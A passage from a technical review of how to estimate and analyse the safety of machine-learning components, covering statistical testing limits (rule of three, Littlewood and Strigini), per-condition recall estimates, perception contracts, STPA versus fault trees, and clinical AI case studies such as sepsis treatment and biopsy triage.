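Suppose the detector has come through n trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make the clean run very unlikely. By convention, the engineer rules out any p that would give it a chance below 5%, so the highest remaining p satisfies:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

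When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

This is the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 clean trials. If the shuttle meets 100 pedestrians a day, the testing takes this long:

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 a day |
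|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 82 years |

Each trial has to be a whole encounter with a pedestrian, and a failure has to be a run of misses long enough to delay braking too much. Single images shouldn't be counted as trials, because successive images of the same woman under the same umbrella are far from independent. At ten images a second, counting them would give 30,000 trials in under an hour.

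The rule also gives the minimum testing that could support the claim, and a good detector will often fail such a test. A detector with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 encounters. Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning a test that tolerates some failures. If the engineer accepts a 5% risk of passing a detector that fails once in 10,000 encounters, and a 20% risk of rejecting one that fails once in 20,000, the test needs about 200,000 encounters.

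### How far testing can go

Aircraft computers have to meet much stricter limits. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times as long. Developers find and fix the faults that often cause failures early, and the remaining faults rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000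 years of running. A detector's weaknesses probably follow a similar pattern, with problems in fog found in the first winter and problems in steam from the laundry found much later.

They also calculated what a clean run is worth to someone with no prior opinion about the program. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

*t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*

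After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. The engineer can be 95% confident of only the next 53.

A supplier's good record gives only limited confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if we start with no prior opinion and all n of a supplier's previous products succeeded, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If a supplier's last eight detectors all met their targets, the formula gives a 10% chance that the ninth won't. It assumes that the ninth project resembles the others, which is hard to establish for software.

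Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. They reject later readers' view that these results set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. Faster computers, for example, now allow much longer simulated tests. The main doubt then shifts from the number of tests to whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers can be trusted.

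An explicit failure model can also make it easier to support a required failure probability by testing. To support Pai's limit of two failures in 10,000 taxi operations directly, testers would need about 15,000 operations without a failure. To support the recall of 0.9 per image that he derived from this limit, they would need only 29 independent images without a miss. The argument then depends mostly on the assumption that errors in successive images are independent. The engineer still has to test that assumption, but can at least identify it from the model.

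### Five people out of 22

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how uneven the evidence for a real detector can be. They trained YOLOv12, a recent version of the YOLO network, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. They then counted how many of the labelled people it found in the validation images and split the counts by weather and time of day:

| Situation | People | Found | Recall |
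|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 22.7% |

The overall recall is close to the recall on clear days. It does not reflect the sharp drop in fog because only 22 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, too few to affect the average.

CUBICS keeps a separate estimate for each situation and expresses it in subjective logic, a method of calculating with probabilities that records how much evidence supports them. Each estimate has three parts that add up to 1. For r people found and s missed:

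*belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)*

*disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)*

*uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)*

With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as cases accumulate. CUBICS calculates a single expected recall by multiplying the uncertainty by a base rate and adding the result to the belief. The base rate is the recall the engineer would assume without data, here 0.5. For fog at dawn or dusk, the belief is 5/24, or 0.208, and the uncertainty is 2/24, or 0.083, so the expected recall is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083, or 0.25.

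The method then combines the situations, weighting each by how often it occurs. The average recall stays at 0.653, but its uncertainty is 21 times as high as when all the people are counted together. Herd and colleagues conclude that counting everyone together can understate the uncertainty.

The practical effect is smaller than that multiple suggests. By the formula above, the higher uncertainty corresponds to about 1,150 observed people instead of 24,650, which widens the 95% range around the average from roughly ±0.6 percentage points to ±2.8. The average may not need a wider range, though. If the people in the data are a random sample of those the car will meet, a plain count estimates the average correctly, however much recall varies between situations. The wider range makes sense when the mix on the road may differ from the mix in the data. For a safety engineer, the separate rows are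 more useful than the combined figure because they show where the detector is weak and where the data are thin.

Only 22 of the 24,650 labelled people, or about 1 in 1,120, are in fog at dawn or dusk. Under the rule of three, a claimed miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for this group would require 30,000 such people with no misses. Collecting that many by chance would mean labelling about 34 million people. The rule could not support the claim for this detector anyway, because it missed 17 of the 22.

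CUBICS can also update its estimates from vehicles in use. Herd and colleagues suggest running the detector in shadow mode, where it processes live images but does not control the vehicle. If the system assigns fog a probability of 80%, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in the alternative situation. In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates settled close to those rates over 5,000 rounds.

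Wrong weather labels are a bigger problem in rare situations than in common ones. If the labels mistakenly put just 1% of the clear-day people, about 42, into the fog group of 22, the expected recall in fog would double from 25% to about 50%, while the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03. Herd and colleagues' own formula therefore suggests that mislabelling can create false confidence in a group this small, although they conclude that it does not and that it mainly blurs the differences between situations.

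They acknowledge other limits of the method. Each added condition multiplies the number of situations. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight situations, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million, most of them with no data. The method also treats all misses within a situation alike, although missing a nearby pedestrian is worse than missing a distant one. They evaluated only one component at a time, so they didn't measure how often a camera and a lidar would miss the same person.

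### Weighting tests by the conditions of use

An engineer who needs test data on pedestrians in fog would send the test vehicle out on foggy mornings or simulate the fog, rather than wait for such cases to turn up by chance. Fog would then be far more common in her test set than at the hospital site, so she would need to know how common it is at the site to calculate an overall failure rate.

Wiesbrock's report, published by the company ITPower Solutions, proposes a way to record such knowledge. The engineer lists everything that can occur in the operating conditions, such as weather, track, signals and people, and divides each into classes. She gives each class a probability and describes the dependencies, for example that fewer people are outside when it rains. An algorithm turns this into a Bayesian network, so the engineer doesn't have to fill in large tables of conditional probabilities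 by hand. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on self-driving trains.

Testers can draw new test cases from the model in realistic proportions or reweight old results. If half the pedestrians in a test of the shuttle's camera appeared in fog, the camera would miss 22.5% of them overall. Reweighting the results to the site's 10% fog lowers that figure to 8.5%. Dong and colleagues applied the same kind of weighting to small regions of images. Reweighting can't help where there are no test cases, and it changes the statistical significance of the results, so testers have to recalculate it.

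Wiesbrock's criticism of tests that cover combinations of conditions evenly also applies to SMIRK's 25 pedestrian scenarios. Borg and colleagues did not choose the scenarios according to how often they occur, so the two collisions don't mean that SMIRK would hit 8% of the pedestrians it meets.

Even with a realistic mix of cases, the average failure rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. The system misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the limit, although the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock therefore requires the system to meet the limit for each group, which multiplies the amount of testing needed.

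The probabilities in the model are estimates, and the classes may be too coarse. Wiesbrock wants engineers to keep dividing each class until the failure rate is probably uniform within it, but he admits that they can hardly do this systematically. He reports that in earlier experiments even rough models gave significantly better results than combinatorial selection.

### Bounds from learning theory

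Kaindl and Kramer wanted to get the failure probability from a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The typical form is:

*true error ≤ training error + f(H, D, δ)*

H is the set of models that training could have produced, D is the training data, and the statement holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The term f grows with the variety of models in H, because a flexible model can fit its examples without learning anything general. It shrinks as the amount of data increases. The engineer would use the resulting limit in the hazard analysis instead of the measured error, and collect more training data if the limit was too high.

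A textbook version of the bound shows the difficulty. If training picks one of N possible models using n independent examples, then:

*f = √((ln N + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ (2n))*

With 1,000 possible models, 30,000 examples and a δ of 5%, f is 1.3%, which is more than 100 times a target of 1 in 10,000. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and f comes to about 1,900%, which is useless because any model satisfies a limit above 100%.

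Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged that traditional bounds of this kind fail for deep networks. Newer bounds were better, but in 2020 they were still orders of magnitude above the measured error. They ranked models in roughly the right order, so they could help developers choose between two networks, but they were too loose to provide a failure probability for a fault tree. Testing on separate images gives a much tighter limit, because the rule of three does not depend on how many models training could have produced.

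The bounds also assume that the training data and the data in use come from the same distribution. Kaindl and Kramer noticed that their own procedure could violate this assumption, because when developers add difficult cases to improve the model, the training data no longer have the same mix of cases as the road. The paper sets out a vision and reports no experiments.

### Old evidence after a change

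Suppose the detector has encountered 100,000 pedestrians in operation and missed 100 of them, a rate of 0.1%. The hospital then gives its staff dark green uniforms, and the detector starts missing 1% of the people it encounters. After another 10,000 pedestrians, it has missed 200 out of 110,000, so the running estimate is 0.18%, less than a fifth of the true rate. CUBICS would produce this underestimate because it gives old and new evidence equal weight. Herd and colleagues suggest gradually discounting old cases, though this makes the estimate less certain when the miss rate hasn't changed.

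A retrained network may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. For example, adding pictures of people under umbrellas to the training data might stop the network from missing them but cause it to miss people in wheelchairs. Littlewood and Strigini found no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair, and they warned that a bad repair can do unlimited damage. According to Kaindl and Kramer, the guidance in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, allows statistics from past use only for exactly the same software.

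Developers can run a retrained network on all the old recorded test images overnight, provided they have not trained it on those images or used the test results to guide the retraining. To repeat the system tests, however, testers have to drive again.

### Are invented numbers worse than none?

When good data are missing, someone may fill the gaps in a fault tree with guesses. The calculation then produces a figure such as 0.247%, which looks measured. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that some practitioners they respected considered probabilities for design faults infeasible and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Ladkin (2005) wrote of claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate: "Best simply to give them up." *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development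 process, because the available methods did not inspire confidence.

The critics are right about single figures with no stated source, like the probabilities in the platoon's Bayesian network. But leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the judgement. Many of them would rely on better development practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who calls one set of practices better is claiming that it leads to fewer accidents, which is also a claim about probabilities. If the calculation shows little reason for confidence before a system goes into use, they consider this "a benefit, not a defect".

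Giving probabilities as intervals avoids much of the false precision. With 5 people found out of 22, the 95% interval for recall is about 8% to 45%, if the cases are independent. Suppose the shuttle's camera did as badly in fog and missed 55% to 92% of pedestrians. Fog accounts for 10% of pedestrians and the lidar misses 20% of those, so both sensors would miss between 1.1% and 1.8% of all pedestrians because of fog, compared with 0.045% because of failures in clear weather. Fog causes nearly all the joint misses at either end of the range, so keeping the shuttle parked in fog is the right first step. A sample of 22 people is enough to support that decision, but not to show that the shuttle is safe.

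An interval leaves out doubts about the test itself. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain part of safety arguments because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge. If an expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and knows nothing about the remaining 1%, the worst case is that the system always fails when the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure could then be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%. More tests of the same kind would hardly lower this figure, so the engineer should first look into the reasons for the 1% doubt.

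Sensitivity analysis means changing an uncertain input to see whether the result changes. Herd and colleagues did this with the base rate. Raising the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 left expected recall at 65% on clear days and increased it from 22% to 28% in fog at dawn or dusk. They had only one example of a truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, and the same change would raise expected recall for that case from 7% to 60%. A decision based on that figure would depend almost entirely on the assumed base rate, so the engineer should either collect more examples or choose a design that works at both 7% and 60% recall.

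The analyst can also leave out the probabilities and use the fault tree only to find which failures are dangerous, alone or in combination. For example, a single false alarm is enough to cause ghost braking. But she then has to judge in some other way whether each failure or combination is rare enough to accept.

### Bounding the error instead

Another way to avoid probabilities is to set a limit on the perception error and prove that the vehicle is safe within it. Researchers call such a limit a perception contract. For each true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, it specifies a set of permitted outputs. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions that it has to meet:

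- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the component's actual output is in the permitted set.
- Correctness: whichever permitted output the controller receives, the vehicle stays in a safe state.

For example, if the shuttle's detector never misjudges a distance by more than two metres, a controller that treats every pedestrian as two metres closer than reported will always brake in time. The engineer can prove this without knowing how often the detector is off by one metre.

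Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse while the vehicle is driving. Their method finds the true states that could have produced the detector's output, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of them were real. They tested this on a simulated cruise control that keeps its lane and follows another car, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 runs were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with learned perception. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and added an average of 2.8% to the journey time.

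The remaining 12 runs failed because the true state was sometimes outside the range the method had calculated. Miao and colleagues had estimated that range from about 5,000 examples, and it contained the true state 91.2% of the time on new test data, whereas the safety proof assumes 100%. The engineer therefore still has to estimate how often the contract fails, and rare conditions make that probability as hard to measure as a miss rate.

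A contract is also less helpful for missed objects than for inaccurate distances. If the detector sometimes misses a pedestrian five metres ahead, the contract has to allow the output "nobody there" in that state. The controller then cannot rule out a pedestrian when the detector reports an empty road, and a shuttle that always assumed the worst case would never move.

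## Hazards that arise without a component failure

A shuttle could hurt people even if its detector never broke its perception contract. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, bases the strongest objection to failure-based analysis on such cases. She argues that accidents come from inadequate control over how the parts of a system behave together, and that often every part is doing what its designers specified.

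### Accidents in which nothing broke

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines that its software had to shut off on landing. Sensors in the legs signalled the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software wasn't supposed to be running at that stage, but its developers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It treated a false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

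A less serious case stopped the car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferry's motion triggered the device in parked cars, and nobody could drive them ashore.

Leveson explains that older methods divide a system into parts, study each part alone and combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same alone as together, if there are no feedback loops, and if analysts can examine interactions in pairs. She considers these assumptions accurate enough for older electromechanical systems. The steering networks that Ul Haq and colleagues tested were part of a feedback loop, so the assumptions did not hold for them.

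Part of the dispute is about the word "failure". Leveson and Thomas don't count a component as failed if it meets its requirements, so for them the lander's software did not fail. The working definition of an ML failure is broader, because it depends on whether an output is what the system needs in that situation. By that definition, the lander's early shutdown would be a failure, and an analyst could put it in a fault tree. But she would first have to think of it, and the written requirements would not have helped her do that.

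Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguish being unreliable from being unsafe. The lander was unsafe although its parts were reliable. STPA is the only method the slides name for such cases.

### STPA on the shuttle

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that grew out of Leveson's view. Suppose the hospital adds a remote operator, who watches eight shuttles from a control room and can hold any of them in place. The shuttles brake automatically for anything in their path, so she rarely has to intervene.

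In step 1, the team defines the purpose of the analysis by listing the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injury or a delayed ambulance. It then lists the hazards that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around the system, such as "the shuttle enters a closed area". Each hazard is then reversed to give a safety constraint, in this case that the shuttle must not enter a closed area. "The operator is distracted" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it doesn't belong on the list.

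The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming back up. The site manager decides how many shuttles one operator watches. The operator can hold or release a shuttle, and the braking controller operates the brakes. Each controller bases its actions on a process model, its representation of what it controls.

**Step 3: find the unsafe control actions.** The team takes each command and asks when it would be dangerous. There are four possibilities, shown here for the operator's "hold" command:

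| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | A steward signals that the road is closed, and the operator does not hold the shuttle. |
| Given | The operator holds the shuttle across the ambulance entrance. |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator holds the shuttle only after it has entered the closed area. |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The operator releases the shuttle before the road reopens. |

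Every entry has to include the context, because holding a shuttle is usually harmless.

**Step 4: Loss scenarios.** The team writes scenarios that explain how a loss could happen. In one, roofers are about to lower a load of tiles onto the road, and a steward beside the road holds up a stop sign. The detector correctly reports a person beside the path, and the lidar correctly reports a clear path because the tiles are still hanging above its field of view. The controller drives on at 5 metres per second, as specified. The shuttle is 40 metres from the closed area and needs 5 metres to stop, so it must start braking within seven seconds. The radio link takes one second, which leaves the operator six to respond, but she takes nine after a month in which no shuttle has needed her.

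Her screen highlights a shuttle only when it requests help, and nothing has triggered a request from this one. Her process model is that a silent shuttle is safe, and a month of experience has confirmed it. The hospital could have the screen highlight stewards, give her fewer shuttles to monitor, hold regular drills or make the shuttles slow down near roadworks, but a more accurate detector would not help.

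The team also has to consider commands that are correct but have no effect, for example because the radio link drops out. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method, so the late command stays on the list even if a safeguard would usually prevent the accident.

Step 4 of STPA still depends on what the analysts can imagine. Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly because beginners get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

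### Clinicians who trust the machine too much

A doctor who uses diagnostic AI, much like the operator, has to notice the occasional case in which she shouldn't follow the machine. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the advice gave no significant protection. The paper also cites studies that found clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, so a system that warns too often can also lose their attention.

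*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to a control structure containing the clinician, the diagnostic system and a module that explains the system's results. It identifies 12 unsafe control actions. For example, the clinician may not check a diagnosis properly, or may reject the system's advice altogether. The paper traces the 12 actions to 22 loss scenarios. In one, the clinician misreads a technically correct explanation because it doesn't fit her way of thinking.

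The first hazard listed is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system. Under the handbook's rules, this is a cause rather than a hazard, because it describes one controller and not the state of the whole system. A team that started from the hazard "the patient receives the wrong treatment" would also look for causes unrelated to trust.

One proposed safeguard compares two methods of highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the diagnosis, and warns the clinician when they disagree. Hagiwara and colleagues treat an agreement of 0.4 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, as low. On their 40 test images of skin lesions, agreement averaged 0.13 and varied little, so the clinician would see a warning for nearly every image. Their example of a useful warning scored 0.363, far above that average. They have not yet tested the interface with clinicians, who might soon learn to ignore such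 a frequent warning.

### Four hazards in treating sepsis

The AI Clinician recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection in which organs start to fail. It suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers trained it on intensive-care records by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

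This reward doesn't specify which doses are dangerous along the way. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, therefore began with the hazards. Using clinical experts and the literature, they described four situations in which a patient would probably get too much or too little of one of the treatments. They then checked how often doctors had made these decisions in 984,269 recorded decision points:

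| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points with this condition | Doctors chose the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, but high pressure in the central veins and much fluid already retained | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

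The AI Clinician chose the unsafe decision less often than the doctors in three of the four situations. The difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant.

Festor and colleagues then turned the hazards into safety requirements for training. They retrained the model, subtracting 30 points from the reward for each unsafe decision, a penalty they chose by trial and error. Doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original model recommended 20,079, and the retrained model recommended 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors made. The retrained model more often recommended a low dose of vasopressors, possibly to correct low blood pressure that would otherwise have gone untreated.

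The estimated value of the model's treatment policy fell from 99.5 to 90, while the doctors' policy scored about 0. Some of this fall is automatic, because the new score includes the penalties. All these values are estimates from old records, since no patient received the recommended treatment.

The improvement is modest, given that the same four rules defined both the penalty and the test and that the counts come from the training data. A simple filter could have blocked all 18,929 recommendations, but it would also have blocked some good ones, because doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, such as after certain brain haemorrhages. Doctors probably had similar reasons for some of their "unsafe" decisions. They tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and the records included some patients at the end of life.

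The study's main contribution is that it identified clinical hazards before deciding what counted as a model failure. The model's reward alone could not have shown that "no fluid" was a failure, but a clinical hazard gave the developers a rule they could check. However, the study covers only one of the two controllers, the model. A bad recommendation reaches the patient only if a doctor follows it, and Festor and colleagues did not test how doctors would respond.

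### Missed biopsies that harmed nobody

A study of colon biopsies traced the errors of an AI tool, IGUANA, to their effects on patients. IGUANA sorts microscope slides into normal and abnormal. Its developers want it to report normal slides automatically, so no pathologist would see an abnormal slide that it had classed as normal.

*Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) examined the tool's results on 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients of a British hospital trust. The tool had missed 220 of the abnormal slides (10.4%), and 7.9% of patients had at least one missed slide. Pathologists re-examined the missed slides. A clinical team then read the patients' records and judged what would have happened if the hospital had relied on the tool.

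For 129 of the patients, IGUANA had processed every biopsy from the examination, so the team could judge the effect on the patient as a whole. The team also judged every missed slide as if it had been the patient's only one:

| Harm | Judged by patient, with all biopsies (129 patients) | Judged by slide, as if it were the only one (219 slides) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 42.9% |
| Minimal | 7.8% | 41.1% |
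| Minor | 2.3% | 14.6% |
| Moderate | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Major | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Patients were most often protected because IGUANA had flagged another of their biopsies, which happened in 40 instances. In 39, the missed abnormality was a low-risk polyp that the doctor had already removed. Other patients were already receiving the right treatment, or had an abnormality too minor for anyone to act on.

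Evans and colleagues conclude that a higher error rate can be clinically acceptable if the surrounding system prevents harm. This is the reasoning behind an AND gate, but they support it better than multiplying averages would, because they checked what else was known about each patient. Their count therefore includes any tendency for one patient's biopsies to be missed together.

The conclusion is weaker for rare, serious harm. One missed slide would have caused major harm, a rate of about 1 in 2,080 patients. At that rate, a laboratory that handles 20,000 patients a year would have about ten such cases annually. With only one observed case, the true rate could be more than five times as high. The study also doesn't compare IGUANA's misses with pathologists' own, so it can't show whether the tool would make patients safer or less safe.

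The protections could also change once the tool is in use. Three patients escaped harm because doctors had started the right treatment after seeing inflammation during the examination. A doctor who receives an automatic "normal" report might stop that treatment. Doctors might also take fewer biopsies to save time, removing the most common protection without knowing that the tool depended on it.

### From the model to the patient

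*From model failure to system harm* divides the path to harm into five stages. In the case of the missed biopsies, a weakness exists before the tool is used, such as too few examples of a rare cancer. The tool then classifies a slide as normal. Because the report is automatic, no pathologist checks it. The patient's treatment starts late, and the disease gets worse. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a checkpoint at each stage, with something to measure, a person responsible and an agreed response if the measurement gets too high.

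These hazards can also start with a correct output. Suppose a clinic has 100 specialist appointments a week, and a new AI tool correctly identifies 120 patients a week who need one. The clinic hasn't planned for the extra referrals, so the queue grows by 20 patients a week, and after half a year a new patient waits more than five weeks. Patients with urgent conditions now wait behind people whom the clinic would previously have found later or not at all.

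The best cited evidence on what happens between a model's output and harm to a patient comes from 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinicians used a language model for advice. Reviewers judged its recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes, so clinicians kept out fewer than half. In 118 consultations, however, using the model fully removed an existing risk. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the model.

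An engineer who looked only at the harmful recommendations would conclude that the model was dangerous, but might miss a weak check by looking only at the trial. Sebin and Karaman Sebin chose their evidence to illustrate the path rather than searching the literature systematically. Nobody has yet tested whether their checkpoints reduce harm.

### Failures in STPA, people in fault trees

People who model ML failures explicitly can accept most of this. Step 4 of STPA lists component failures and design errors among the causes of unsafe control actions. If the hospital trains the detector to highlight stewards on the operator's screen, "detector misses the steward" becomes one explanation for her late command. Hagiwara and colleagues also include flawed diagnostic algorithms among their causes, although they leave a closer analysis of the algorithms out of scope.

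In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) present a version of STPA called DeepSTPA. It extends the control structure to the development of the ML component, including its data, and models the functions of individual network layers to find root causes. They compare it with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency-braking system.

Fault trees can also include people. The hospital tree that Mercolli and colleagues drew includes physicians who overlook a faulty AI output. For the shuttle, the engineer can add "operator responds too late", but must not give it a fixed probability. Suppose the shuttles need the operator 100 times a year and the operator is late 2% of the time, causing two dangerous events a year. The developers then improve the software so that the shuttles need the operator only ten times a year. With so little practice, the operator is late 30% of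 the time, causing three dangerous events a year. A tree that still used 2% would predict 0.2 events a year.

These invented figures show how a better component can make the whole system more dangerous. An engineer can represent this in a Bayesian network by making the operator's delay depend on how often the shuttles need help. STPA makes the engineer more likely to think of this dependence, because she has to ask what feedback each controller gets.

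### Both methods on the same system

Direct comparisons on ML systems are scarce. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image generator for artists, using interviews with eight people who worked on such models and workshops with 15 artists. They analysed three stages:

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
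|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the generator with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, but the lists were deliberately incomplete, so the totals mean little. Many entries overlapped. For example, both lists included the risk that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups.

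Only STPA produced entries about teams. In one, the team responsible for ethical questions sends its filtering requirements to the product team too late. In another, the product team gives the generator the wrong constraints because it never sees the results of the image filter. FMEA was especially thorough on the individual steps of a process.

The difference may come partly from what the analysts put in each diagram. Their FMEA of the training data began with a list of filtering steps. If the list had included "agree on the requirements", FMEA would have prompted them to ask how that step could go wrong. The same person also led both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other. None of the analysts had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and nobody checked which of the predicted problems occurred.

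Hagiwara and colleagues rate HAZOP as less explicit than STPA about how people and AI interact, but they did not apply HAZOP to their own system. For ordinary software, *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) gives firmer evidence. Participants who used STPA were 12% more effective than those who used FMEA but took 22 minutes longer, and they were 21% more effective than those who used fault trees but took 28 minutes longer. At least for people doing a short exercise, this contradicts Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA takes much less time than the older methods.

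### What still divides the two sides

Leveson and Thomas object to failure probabilities for software and people because neither fails at random. Weighting inputs by how often they occur, as Burton does, partly answers this objection for ML components. The deeper worry is how organisations use the numbers. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people multiply several low probabilities, often supplied by the manufacturers, and then ignore the result because it is so small. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

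STPA is the better guide to what the hospital should measure, but as a worst-case method it doesn't estimate how often each loss scenario would happen. The hospital can rank the scenarios by how bad the loss would be, but it needs an estimate of their frequency to decide whether to use IGUANA. It also needs to know how often the operator takes more than six seconds, which it could measure with unannounced drills. By the rule of three, 300 drills without a late response would support a claim that less than 1% of responses are late, provided that the drills resemble real events.

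The other disagreement is about what the word "failure" draws attention to. Kroll and colleagues argue that focusing on the model hides causes in management, incentives and communication. They point to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors had known about the risk, but the organisation did not act on it.

One AI example is a model that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their past care as a measure of how ill they were. In the United States, less is spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same illness, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure caused it. A test of how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

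Under the working definition, the model's scores were failures because the health system needed to know who was ill. A fault tree could include them and trace them to the wrong measure. Many analysts would stop there, since the developers can replace the measure. Kroll and colleagues would also ask who chose it, who reviewed the choice, and whether anyone aware of how unequal the spending was had a chance to object. An analyst could add those questions to a fault tree, but a control structure that includes the managers makes them harder to leave out.

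## Cost, upkeep and what standards ask for

A fault tree that covers the detector, its training data and the people who commissioned it needs authors from several professions. The hospital's safety engineer can derive a hazard and draw the gates, but she may not know how training affects a network's errors. The ML developers do, but they usually work with average accuracy and may never have seen a fault tree. Nurses and porters know that people step out from behind parked ambulances, but not that this affects what a camera can detect.

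The National Academies see the same gap between machine learning and safety engineering. ML researchers have focused almost entirely on components in isolation and seldom use system models, formal specifications or FMEA. Safety engineers work to standards that require traceable and interpretable components, which ML researchers are still learning to build.

### Thirty practitioners on FMEA and STPA

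Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022 for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. All worked on the social and ethical risks of ML products, such as unfair treatment of some groups of users. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then spent ten minutes per method discussing how they would apply it to an ML system they had already assessed.

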